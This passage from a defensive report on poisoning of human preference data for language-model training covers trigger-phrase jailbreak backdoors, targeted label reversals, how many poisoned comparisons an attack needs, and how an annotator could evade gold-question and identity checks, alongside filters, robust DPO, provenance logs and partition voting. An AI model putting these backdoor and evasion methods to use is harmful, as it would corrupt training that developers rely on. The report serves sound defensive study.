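Some newer filters examine what each example would do to the model. They calculate its gradient, which shows how training on that example would change the model's parameters. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, measure how widely the change is spread. They find the $k$ strongest directions in the gradient (16 by default) and calculate

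$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \ln p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is direction $j$'s share of their combined strength. The result is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all are equally strong. Poisoned examples tended to score higher, perhaps because they have to teach both the ordinary task and the backdoor.

This filter found every poisoned example and reduced the attack's success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. ONION, an older defence that removes words with an unusual effect on perplexity, left the success rate above 50% in 12 of the 16. It did worst when the trigger was a biblical writing style, which contains no odd word to remove.

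The conditions favoured the new filter, because every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link and poison made up 10% of the data. On one dataset, F1 scores of 70% to 73% with perfect recall imply that slightly under half of the flagged examples were clean, and that the filter flagged roughly 9% of all clean examples. If that rate held in a dataset of 100,000 with only 90 poisoned examples, the developer would discard about 9,000 clean examples to remove the 90 poisoned ones.

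Other gradient methods require the developer to specify which behaviour to protect. *GradShield* (2026) multiplies an example's gradient by the gradient of a safety score on a separate set of test prompts, to estimate whether training on the example would make the model less safe. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares examples with the harmful outputs a model produces after training. In the best case, it ranked insecure code as more suspicious than secure code in 86.5% of pairs. Either method could miss examples that teach a preference for one brand, since a model can recommend Coca-Cola and still refuse every dangerous request.

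A filter designed for safety can still leave much of the harm in place. *DataShield* (2026) reports tests of such a filter on ordinary instruction data, with no attacker involved. After the researchers removed the riskiest 20% of the data and fine-tuned Llama 3 on the rest, attacks on one set of harmful requests succeeded 60% of the time in the worst case, up from 12.75% before fine-tuning.

A developer can also compare new data with verified examples. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) did this for images, using a small set of verified clean and poisoned examples. In tests without triggers on a standard image dataset, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. It may not do as well on text.

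The reference examples also have to be labelled correctly. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which five defences that relied on a clean reference set failed when less than 1% of it was poisoned. One of them performed worse than random guessing with a single bad image among 100. A developer who built a reference set from the work of annotators with high gold scores could include poisoned examples, because the attacker in the running example may be one of those annotators.

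## Does training that tolerates labelling mistakes also tolerate deliberate ones?

Some bad labels get past every check, so developers also depend on training methods that tolerate mistakes. Preference training copes well with sloppy annotators' random errors, because they mostly cancel out. A malicious annotator's errors all push the model in the same direction, and a method that corrects for random errors can even strengthen their effect. The most reassuring evidence comes from a 2023 experiment in which an attacker had to poison about 5% of the data to put a backdoor in the finished chatbot. However, something other than noise tolerance probably protected the chatbot at lower rates.

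### Correcting for a known error rate

If careless annotators reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random, correct labels still outnumber reversed ones by $1-2\varepsilon$ of the total. The model still learns the correct answer as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half and the errors don't depend on the content.

Much of the research on noisy preferences concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of direct preference training. The developer starts with a reference model, usually one that has already learned from written answers. Training then makes the chosen answer $y_w$ more likely relative to the rejected answer $y_l$. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

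$$L = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability, and $\beta$ sets how closely the new model stays tied to the reference.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adjusted this loss for data in which each label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. For each comparison, they calculate the loss for the label as recorded and for the opposite label, and combine them:

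$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{as labelled}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To see why this works, let $L$ be the loss for the correct label and $R$ the loss for the wrong one. The annotator records the correct label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$, so the corrected loss is on average

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon R\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)R-\varepsilon L\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L = L.$$

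The $R$ terms cancel, leaving the loss that correct labels would have given. However, in the researchers' theoretical analysis, the developer needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons for the same guarantee, which is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews. They randomly reversed 40% of the labels in 10,000 comparisons. Ordinary DPO still did fairly well, and its reviews had an average sentiment score of 0.88 after 1,000 training steps. With the correction, the score was 0.99, the same as with clean labels.

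### A low average rate can hide a trigger

The correction uses one error rate for the whole dataset. In the running example, honest annotators disagree on 27% of comparisons. If each of them independently makes errors at rate $\varepsilon$, they disagree $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ of the time, so 27% disagreement implies an error rate of about 16%. This treats every honest difference of opinion as a mistake, but it gives the developer an estimate to use.

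If a malicious annotator writes their own prompts, puts a secret phrase in 40 of them and reverses the label on each, the error rate across 100,000 comparisons rises by about 0.03 percentage points. Nobody would notice that increase, but the error rate among comparisons containing the phrase is 100%.

If the developer assumes a rate $\varepsilon$ but the true rate in some group of comparisons is $q$, the same averaging gives an expected corrected loss for that group of

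$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon-q)\,L + (q-\varepsilon)\,R}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

When $q=\varepsilon$, this equals $L$, as intended. For comparisons with the secret phrase, $q=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.16$, so it equals about $1.24R - 0.24L$, whereas ordinary DPO would give $R$. The correction therefore trains the model towards the attacker's choice and also away from the honest one.

Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method pushes the model harder in the wrong direction whenever a label is reversed. They accept this because correct labels outnumber reversed ones, so the average push is in the right direction. This holds across the whole dataset, but not among the comparisons that contain the attacker's phrase.

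If the attacker can reverse only 40 of the 2,000 comparisons on an ordinary topic, the error rate there rises from 16% to about 18%. The correction is then only slightly off, but even without it the honest labels would have outweighed the attacker's.

### A backdoor that struggled to reach the chatbot

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tests an attack on the whole RLHF process. The attacker is an annotator who writes harmful requests, ends each one with a secret word, and marks the more harmful of two machine-written answers as better. The aim is a chatbot that answers any harmful request containing the word but otherwise behaves safely.

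The researchers simulated this attacker by editing a stored dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, which Anthropic had collected to make models less harmful. They used Llama-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The smaller reward model chose the answer that people had originally preferred this often on new comparisons:

| Share of data poisoned | Poisoned comparisons | Correct without the secret word | Correct with the secret word |
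|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 212 comparisons was enough to make the reward model score the harmful answer higher more than half the time when the word was present. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons didn't fall, even with a tenth of the data poisoned.

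The finished chatbot was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared at both model sizes only when the researchers poisoned at least 5% of the data. When they ran the reinforcement learning stage twice, 3% was enough, but the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. A narrower attack that poisoned only requests about murder also worked at 3% but had limited effect on other harmful topics. The researchers report the narrow attack's effect on the chatbot only at 3%, so a smaller share might also work.

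Rando and Tramèr hypothesize that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to cope with annotators who often disagree, but their own results fit this poorly. The reward model is the part that learns from the disputed human labels, so tolerance of noise should have protected it, yet it failed at a 0.5% poisoning rate. The chatbot resisted the attack during reinforcement learning, which uses the reward model's scores instead of human labels.

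They also give a more convincing reason. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The attacker's prompts are still used, but the attacker can no longer label answers directly or influence which ones appear. If this is what protected the chatbot, a developer who uses DPO can't count on the same protection, because DPO has no separate stage in which the model learns from its own answers.

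The 5% figure is still good news for the developer in the running example, because an attacker would have to poison 5,000 comparisons, the entire output of two and a half annotators. An attacker who reversed that many labels would be easy to catch from their disagreement rate. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer did not check for malicious labels. They also assumed that the same person wrote each prompt and judged the answers, as in Anthropic's data collection, and note that using two different people could make the process more robust.

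But if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for written answers, the attacker would need about 2,130 comparisons for the general backdoor, slightly more than one annotator supplies. The narrow backdoor would need 1,280 or fewer. Rando and Tramèr think the share matters more, because running the second stage twice at 3% had less effect than running it once at 5%. However, the second run reused the same poisoned prompts, and they never varied the size of the dataset, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

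### Choosing which labels to reverse

In a direct comparison of chosen and random reversals, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a chatbot give longer answers, which cost more when a company charges by length. Their attacker can't add a secret word or write anything. The attacker can only reverse labels, and uses a method called RankPoison to pick them in three steps:

1. Find the comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer.
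2. Keep those in which an untampered reward model gives the two answers similar scores, so that reversing the label does little harm to safety training.
3. Reverse the ones with the biggest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

They compared this with reversing the same number of labels at random from those found in the first step:

| | Clean labels | Random reversals | Chosen reversals |
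|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Answers that a moderation model rated harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The chosen reversals lengthened the chatbot's answers about twice as much as the random ones did, and they also left the chatbot less harmful. A developer who looked only at safety would have thought the more effective attack was the less serious problem.

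Every one of the "random" reversals favoured the longer answer, whereas a careless annotator would sometimes favour the shorter one by mistake, so their errors would partly cancel. The experiment therefore probably understates the difference between malicious and careless errors.

However, an annotator could not carry out this attack as described. The researchers chose which comparisons to reverse from the whole dataset and used a reward model trained on clean labels. In the running example, reversing 5% of the comparisons would mean 5,000 reversals, but one annotator sees only 2,000 comparisons. An annotator could still apply a rough version to their own work, since anyone can see which answer is longer and guess which choices are close.

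Wang and colleagues also tested a version of the attack limited to questions beginning with "How". The chatbot then gave longer answers than the clean model to 70.2% of those questions and 54.4% of others. This version is harder to spot because it needs no unusual phrase. But fewer than a quarter of the comparisons contained the word "How", so reversing 5% of the dataset meant reversing at least a fifth of those comparisons. One annotator with randomly assigned work could not reverse that many, because they would label only about 2% of the "How" questions.

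*RLHFPoison* shows by experiment that the choice of labels matters, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains why in mathematical terms. The analysis uses a simplified model, called log-linear, in which a fixed list of numbers $\psi(x,y)$ describes each answer and training only adjusts the weight on each number. In this model, reversing a label shifts the training gradient by

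$$v = \beta\big[\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\big],$$

no matter what the model has learned so far. An attacker who knows the data can therefore calculate the effect of every possible reversal in advance, and look for a set whose effects add up to the change they want.

If no single reversal has an effect longer than $B$, then $K$ reversals together can shift the gradient by at most

$$B\sqrt{K+\mu K(K-1)},$$

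where $\mu$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the two most similar effects line up. If 40 reversals all have unrelated effects, their combined shift is at most 6.3 times the largest single one. If they all point the same way, it can be 40 times as large. Careless reversals weaken what the honest labels teach, but otherwise they point in many directions and largely cancel. An attacker looks for reversals that add up.

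The same formula can also show that an attack is impossible. If outweighing the honest data would take a larger shift than the formula allows, no set of $K$ reversals will work. This can happen when many honest labels contradict the change the attacker wants.

The experiments were small. In one, two search methods both found the right seven labels to reverse out of 50, the faster in about a seventh of a millisecond. But the researchers had first picked seven labels and worked out which model reversing them would produce, so they knew a successful attack existed. Seven labels were also 14% of the data. These results show that finding the right labels can be easy for someone who sees the whole dataset, but not that one annotator could find enough of them.

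Adding new comparisons may not be easy either. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, a 2025 theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues found that the number of poisoned comparisons an attacker must add to a fixed preference dataset grows in proportion to the original data. This seems to contradict Souly and colleagues' finding that the number stays nearly constant. A likely explanation is that more honest data counteracts attempts to change the model's general behaviour, but not attempts to make it respond to a secret phrase that only the attacker uses.

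### Training against a fixed number of reversals

Researchers have also designed training methods specifically for malicious labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes one for DPO. The method trains a single model on one dataset, unlike defences that split the data among several models, and doesn't try to identify the malicious labels.

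The developer first chooses $K$, the largest number of malicious reversals they want to guard against. They then score each comparison by the length of $v$, the shift that reversing its label would cause. Reversing a label changes the direction of the shift but not its length, so an attacker who can only reverse labels can't alter the scores. The developer deletes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps the high-scoring comparisons but gives them less weight.

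For a dataset of $N$ comparisons, Yang and colleagues prove that the training gradient then differs from the gradient on the full, honest data by at most

$$\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K},$$

where the $s_{(j)}$ are the scores of the deleted comparisons and $\delta$ is the highest score among those that remain. The first part is the cost of deleting data that may have been perfectly good. The second is the most that any surviving reversals can do. The limit holds whichever $K$ labels the attacker reverses, even if the attacker knows the method.

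The guarantee applies to the same simplified model as the attack analysis, and the tests on more realistic models are preliminary. It holds only if the developer sets $K$ no lower than the real number of reversals. The researchers also assume that training stays within a bounded region, which lets them turn the limit on the gradient into a limit on the finished model. Even then, the limit on the model is loose if the data contain little information about some part of its behaviour, such as how it responds to a rare phrase. The guarantee covers only reversed labels, not triggers that an annotator writes into prompts.

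Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts. In each attack they reversed 48,000 labels, or 30%, which they describe as a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far each trained model's choices moved from those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on honest labels, where zero means no difference:

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | 48,000 comparisons deleted | 48,000 comparisons given less weight |
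|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 48,000 at random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| The 48,000 with the highest scores | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |

With ordinary DPO, reversing the highest-scoring labels moved the model almost four times as far as reversing the same number at random. Deletion worked very well against this attack, but conditions were ideal, because the developer deleted exactly the labels that the attacker had reversed. The first row shows how much is lost by defending against an attack when none occurs.

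Deletion alone did not help against an attack that picked labels to steer the model towards a particular target. With deletion, the trained model's parameters ended up 32.3 units from those of the honest model, compared with 30.7 without any defence. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model cut the distance to 21.2. Much of this improvement came from the penalty. On the measure used in the table, the model moved 0.130 with the penalty alone and 0.118 with both the penalty and deletion.

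The same penalty made things worse when the errors were random. Deletion with the penalty moved the model 0.092 from the honest one, more than twice as far as ordinary DPO with no defence. A developer who tuned training for sloppy annotators would therefore have left out the penalty that helped against this attacker.

The benefits also don't clearly extend to small attacks. Across three datasets, the versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker reversed 20% to 30% of the labels. At lower rates, the defence could do more harm than the attack, and one annotator in 50 can reverse at most 2% of the labels.

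In the running example, a developer who wanted to allow for anything one annotator might do would set $K$ to 2,000. The guarantee would then limit how much up to 2,000 surviving reversals could change the gradient averaged over the whole dataset. The targeted topic has only 2,000 comparisons, so the limit would hold even if an attacker had reversed every label on that topic.

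## What controls on people, access and records does data integrity need?

In the running example, one annotator supplies 2,000 labels. A developer who designs training to withstand that many malicious labels assumes that each annotator has only one account and that nobody changes the data later. Quality control tests neither assumption. To make both more likely to hold, the developer needs to control who can join and what each person can access, and to keep records of what each person did. Most of these controls don't depend on anyone recognising a bad label, so labelling the other 98% of the items carefully doesn't help an attacker get past them.

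### One person, one account

Someone who held five of the 50 accounts would supply 10,000 comparisons, about 200 of them on the targeted topic. Each account would look no more suspicious than the single attacker's did, but the attacker's share of the topic would rise from 2% to 10%. That could reverse the majority wherever less than about 56% of honest labels support it, compared with 51% for a single account. If the developer buys several labels per comparison, two of the attacker's accounts could also outvote an honest annotator. If annotators write their own examples, the attacker could split 90 poisoned ones into 18 per account, less than 1% of each account's work.

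Identity checks make this harder. A vendor can compare a government ID with a live photo of the applicant, then look for accounts that share a face, ID, bank account or device. It can repeat the face check during the job, because a verified person might hand the account to someone else or to software.

People do try to beat these checks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports that ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition service in the second half of 2020, some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. That count excludes any attempts that went undetected. Several US state agencies used the service to verify benefit claimants. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wearing various wigs got it to accept fake driving licences as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

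Even a perfect identity check shows only who someone is, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who applied under their own name or an honest annotator who later took a bribe. But it would make it harder for an annotator dismissed for poisoning to return under a new name.

It would also let the developer cap how much each person labels. A cap near the average workload would have weakened the attacks that Chen and colleagues tested, in which a few accounts each labelled half of the dataset. Caps have little downside when many people can do the work, but they cause delays when only a few can.

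### Keeping annotators from choosing their items

Random assignment stops an attacker from concentrating on one topic. The targeted topic has 2,000 comparisons, which is one annotator's workload. If annotators could pick their own items, the attacker could label the whole topic and leave none of it to honest annotators. Random assignment reduces the attacker's share to about 40 comparisons.

Skipping weakens this protection. With unlimited skips, an attacker could skip items until one on the right topic came up. With a limit of one skip for every five items shown, an attacker who used every skip would see 2,500 items while labeling 2,000, and only about 50 would be on the topic. The developer can let people skip questions they don't understand, as long as the software enforces a limit. A log of skips by topic would also help, since few honest people skip everything except questions about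 one company.

Random assignment is easy to automate, but it conflicts with matching work to skill. A developer wants doctors to judge medical answers, and if five doctors split those answers, a malicious one labels a fifth of them. Assigning the answers at random among the five at least prevents that doctor from taking more.

It offers much less protection when annotators write their own prompts, because they can add a secret phrase whatever subject the developer assigns.

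### Separating writing, judging and setting gold questions

Separation of duties means that no one can complete a sensitive task alone. The attack that Rando and Tramèr tested needs both a trigger and the label that gives the trigger its effect, and separating duties in annotation stops one person from supplying both.

Suppose the software sends every prompt to a randomly chosen annotator other than its writer for judging. If an attacker puts a secret phrase in 40 prompts, honest colleagues will judge the answers, and most will choose the safer one. Those 40 examples would then teach the model to ignore the phrase. Two colluding annotators among the 50 would do little better, because each would receive only about one in 49 of the other's prompts.

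Gold questions need the same separation. Turning items that annotators agree on into new gold questions, as *SemStyle* did, saves money but lets annotators help set the standard they are measured against. If the attacker in the running example could set the two gold questions on the targeted topic, they could record the wrong answer as correct. Honest annotators would then usually fail both questions and average 88.4%, while the attacker, who knows the expected answers, would average 90.2%. A developer who looked at gold scores by topic would suspect the honest annotators.

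Splitting the work takes longer because a second person has to read each prompt. It also suits some tasks poorly. In an open-ended conversation, the same person usually writes and judges, because each message they write depends on the model's last answer. When annotators write the answers themselves, the second person can only approve, edit or reject them, and poisoned text may read like good work. A vendor's project manager who controls several of the roles could bypass the separation.

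### A second vendor for sensitive topics

A developer can guard against collusion within one vendor by having a second vendor also label the comparisons on sensitive topics. For the targeted topic, this would add 2,000 labels, or 2%, to the developer's order. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports prices of $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison, so the extra labels would cost $200 to $1,400.

If the developer has picked the right topic, all 40 of the attacker's comparisons on it would get a second label, so the topic-level check described earlier would catch this attacker about 95% of the time. Adding second labels to the whole dataset would cost 50 times as much and work no better on this topic.

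The two vendors would disagree on about 560 of the 2,000 comparisons, and nearly all of those disagreements would be honest. The developer would need its own staff, or a third vendor, to settle them. The developer also has to list the sensitive topics in advance, and it would probably include weapons and medical advice but miss less obvious targets such as soft drinks.

Two vendors may also be less independent than they look. Freelancers can register with several platforms, and vendors can hire the same subcontractor. To ensure that the second label comes from a different person, the vendors would have to share identity information or let a third party compare it. The vendors may also depend on the same software, which became a practical concern in 2026.

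### The Mercor breach and access after submission

Someone who can edit the database can poison the data without being an annotator. Gold questions and sample reviews are used during annotation, so they don't catch changes made afterward.

In March 2026, an intruder got into systems at Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The intruder got in through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. According to LiteLLM, as reported in TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, someone compromised a maintainer's account and published two unauthorised versions of the library on 24 March. LiteLLM thought the attack had probably begun with Trivy, a security tool used in its own release process, which would mean that Mercor's exposure started with software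 another organisation was using.

Mercor confirmed the breach to Fortune, saying that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The malicious code collected passwords and other credentials, which can keep working after the code is removed. Nolan reports that the code was gone from LiteLLM within hours of its discovery, but Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) gives the period of unauthorised access as 24 to 30 March.

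The public accounts describe theft. Mercor said in its notice that the intruder downloaded data. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records. In a separate update, Mercor (2026) called the effect on customer information "very limited", because many customers have annotators work on the customers' own platforms. Neither Mercor nor Fortune reports that anyone altered training data, but Mercor didn't say in its two June statements whether investigators looked for alterations or whether the intruder could have made any. The breach shows that outsiders can reach a data vendor through its software, but it isn't a known case of poisoning.

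Theft could still help someone poison data later. The Next Web (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed labelling protocols and the criteria that AI companies use to select data. An attacker who read them would know much more about which checks poisoned data would have to pass.

The breach also shows a risk of identity checks. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the stolen material appeared to include identity documents and recordings of faces and voices. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The plaintiffs alleged that the breach had exposed facial data, interview recordings and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor strongly disputed the claims, which it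 called speculative, and later said that the breach affected the sensitive information of only a very limited subset of its nearly five million experts.

Images of faces and identity documents stolen from one vendor could help an attacker pass another vendor's identity check. A vendor can reduce this risk by deleting the images and keeping only the result of each check, but then it can't compare new applicants' faces with old ones.

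Restricted write access deals with tampering more directly. Once an annotator submits an example, the software locks it. Anyone correcting it has to add a new version, which a second person approves, and the original stays in the database. Programs that only need to read the data get no permission to change it. These controls stop an annotator from reversing labels after they pass review, and they limit what an intruder can do with one stolen password.

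It doesn't help if an intruder steals an administrator's credentials, or if malicious software changes a label before the annotator submits it. It also slows honest corrections and complicates requests to delete personal data. Mercor says it has audited the outside software it depends on, tightened network controls and begun replacing credentials regularly since the breach. These measures make both theft and tampering harder.

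### Records that show who made each example

A provenance record shows where each example came from. For annotation data, it should at least identify who handled the example, when, for which subcontractor and with which version of each tool, as well as anyone who reviewed or changed it.

Suppose the developer in the running example learns that one annotator was malicious. If it recorded who labeled each comparison, it can remove that person's 2,000 comparisons and keep the other 98,000. If the 50 annotators came from five subcontractors, ten from each, and it recorded only the subcontractor, 20,000 comparisons are in doubt. With no record, it may have to treat all 100,000 as suspect.

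| What the record identifies | Comparisons in doubt | Cost of labelling them again |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator | 2,000 | $200 to $1,400 |
| Only the subcontractor | 20,000 | $2,000 to $14,000 |
| Nothing | 100,000 | $10,000 to $70,000 |

Even without a record, a developer who knew the targeted topic could discard all 2,000 comparisons on it, but that would lose about 1,960 honest labels to remove 40 bad ones, and it would miss anything the attacker had done elsewhere. The record's usefulness also depends on how well the developer checks annotators' identities. If the attacker held five accounts and the developer knew about only one, the developer would remove 2,000 of the attacker's comparisons and leave the other 8,000.

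An intruder who can change the data may be able to change an ordinary log too. Developers can make a log tamper-evident with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any record into a short code. In practice, any change to the record produces a different code. To link the records, the software calculates each code from the new record $r_i$ and the previous code:

$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1}).$$

If somebody changes the hundredth record, its code and all the later codes no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the developer should regularly give the latest one to an outside party, whose copy the intruder can't change.

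Websites already depend on public logs of security certificates that nobody can change without being noticed. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) explains that engineers created these logs after hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates, in 2011. The paper contrasts the logs with the claims AI developers publish about their models, which come with no proof and are often vague about the training data.

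Such a record would help after a breach like Mercor's. If a developer had collected the 100,000 comparisons evenly over 100 days, about 7,000 would date from the seven days of unauthorised access. The developer could use the tool versions to narrow these to the examples that had passed through affected systems. For older examples, it could compare the current codes with those it had stored elsewhere before 24 March. If they matched, nobody had altered those examples since.

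However, a matching code doesn't show that the label was honest. A label that a malicious annotator reversed is still an accurate record of what that annotator chose. Provenance records stop people from changing data unnoticed and make it possible to clean up after an attacker, but someone still has to identify the attacker.

Calculating the codes takes little computation. It is harder to persuade every vendor and subcontractor to keep records in the same format and to name the people who did the work. To protect annotators' privacy, a vendor could give the developer a permanent number for each person and keep the names itself. The developer would then depend on the vendor to assign the numbers honestly.

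### What official guidance and the EU AI Act ask for

Governments have begun to recommend several of these controls. The most detailed text is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends a signed, append-only record of changes to data, so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". It also recommends that whoever changes a dataset sign the change, and explicitly includes data for RLHF. It advises organisations to protect data against insiders as well as hackers from the moment they receive it. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the guidance tells them to abort the run and audit the data.

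The guidance also advises organisations to consider asking data suppliers for a formal certificate that their systems contain no known compromised data. A supplier that hadn't noticed an attack could truthfully sign one.

Some of its advice on detecting poisoning is less useful here. It suggests adding clean data until the poisoned examples are outnumbered. This may work for a topic that honest annotators also label, but Souly and colleagues found that unrelated clean data does little to dilute a backdoor. The guidance also treats abrupt, dramatic changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack and gradual ones as a sign that the world has changed. But the attacker in the running example would hardly change average performance.

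The guidance is voluntary and mainly meant for organisations that use AI in their daily operations. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which is voluntary guidance, says that general damage from poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures, but that targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging to defend against". To reduce the risk, it suggests access controls, data validation, and methods for proving where a dataset came from and that nobody has altered it. It also notes that researchers mostly study the harder case, in which the attacker doesn't control the labels, because an attacker who does can simply supply wrong ones. Much of the research on targeted poisoning therefore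 doesn't cover malicious annotators.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a report for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists annotation pipelines among the possible routes for poisoning. Hershkovitz wants government agencies to require provenance and integrity controls during dataset and model development, not only at deployment. The timing matters for annotation because nobody can reliably reconstruct who wrote an example if the vendor never recorded it.

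Unlike guidance, the EU AI Act imposes legal duties, and it treats data quality and poisoning separately. Article 10 requires data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. It lists annotation and labelling among the processes providers must manage. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". A provider could therefore have excellent agreement rates and gold scores under Article 10 and still need further measures under Article 15. Neither article specifically requires separate reviewers or a signed record for each example.

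These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Both articles cover only high-risk systems, so a general-purpose chatbot doesn't fall under them just because paid annotators helped to train it.

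## How can a developer limit and find the damage of an annotator it did not catch?

Suppose the malicious annotator in the running example has passed every check, and the developer is about to train on all 100,000 comparisons. The developer can still limit how much one person affects the model. The most effective way is to train several models on different people's data and combine their outputs by vote, though this reduces accuracy somewhat and takes more computing power. Finding the damage after training is harder, because most methods work well only once someone has seen the model misbehave or knows what to test for.

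### Capping each person's share of a topic

A cap on total workload doesn't stop one person from dominating a small topic. Suppose one doctor labels 1,000 of 2,000 medical comparisons and four colleagues label 250 each. If the busiest doctor is malicious, they can reverse almost any result. The developer can correct this even after the work is finished by counting each of that doctor's labels as a quarter of a label. Every doctor then has a 20% share, and the attacker can reverse a result only if fewer than 62.5% of the honest labels support it.

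The drawback is that 2,000 labels now count as only 1,250. With only five doctors, the developer also can't reduce every doctor's share below 20%. In the running example, random assignment already limits each annotator to about 2% of the labels on the topic, so a cap would add little.

A cap doesn't help against a secret phrase, because the attacker wrote every example that contains it. The developer could discard examples with phrases that only one annotator uses, but this would also remove some honest examples, because honest annotators have favourite phrases and unusual interests.

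### Separate models that vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed dividing the training data into non-overlapping groups, training a model on each group, and taking a vote among the models. Adding or removing one training example can affect only one model's vote.

Levine and Feizi used a fixed formula to assign individual examples to groups. In the running example, that would scatter the attacker's 40 reversed labels across every group. If the developer instead assigns each annotator to one group, everything that person wrote or labelled stays in a single model's training data.

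Suppose the developer trains five reward models, each on the 20,000 comparisons from ten annotators. If the winning answer gets $n_1$ votes and the other gets $n_2$, the number of corrupted models the decision can withstand is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A 5–0 decision withstands two and a 4–1 decision withstands one. A 3–2 decision withstands none, because one changed vote could reverse it.

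Unlike a cap, the vote can protect against a secret phrase. Only the attacker's group contains the phrase, so only one reward model learns to favour harmful answers when the phrase appears. The other four can outvote that model if they agree. This holds whichever examples the attacker chose, because the calculation allows for the worst vote the corrupted model could cast.

Close decisions remain vulnerable. If each reward model had a 73% chance of picking the answer people prefer, and their errors were independent, about 39% of decisions would split 3–2. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real share would probably be lower. But the guarantee covers each decision separately, not the chatbot that learns from them, so an attacker who tipped many close decisions in the same direction could still influence the chatbot.

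Extra accounts also weaken the protection. If an attacker held five of the 50 accounts and the developer assigned annotators to groups at random, the attacker would have an account in at least three of the five groups about 93% of the time. If all five accounts came through one subcontractor, grouping annotators by subcontractor would limit the attacker to one vote.

### What the vote costs

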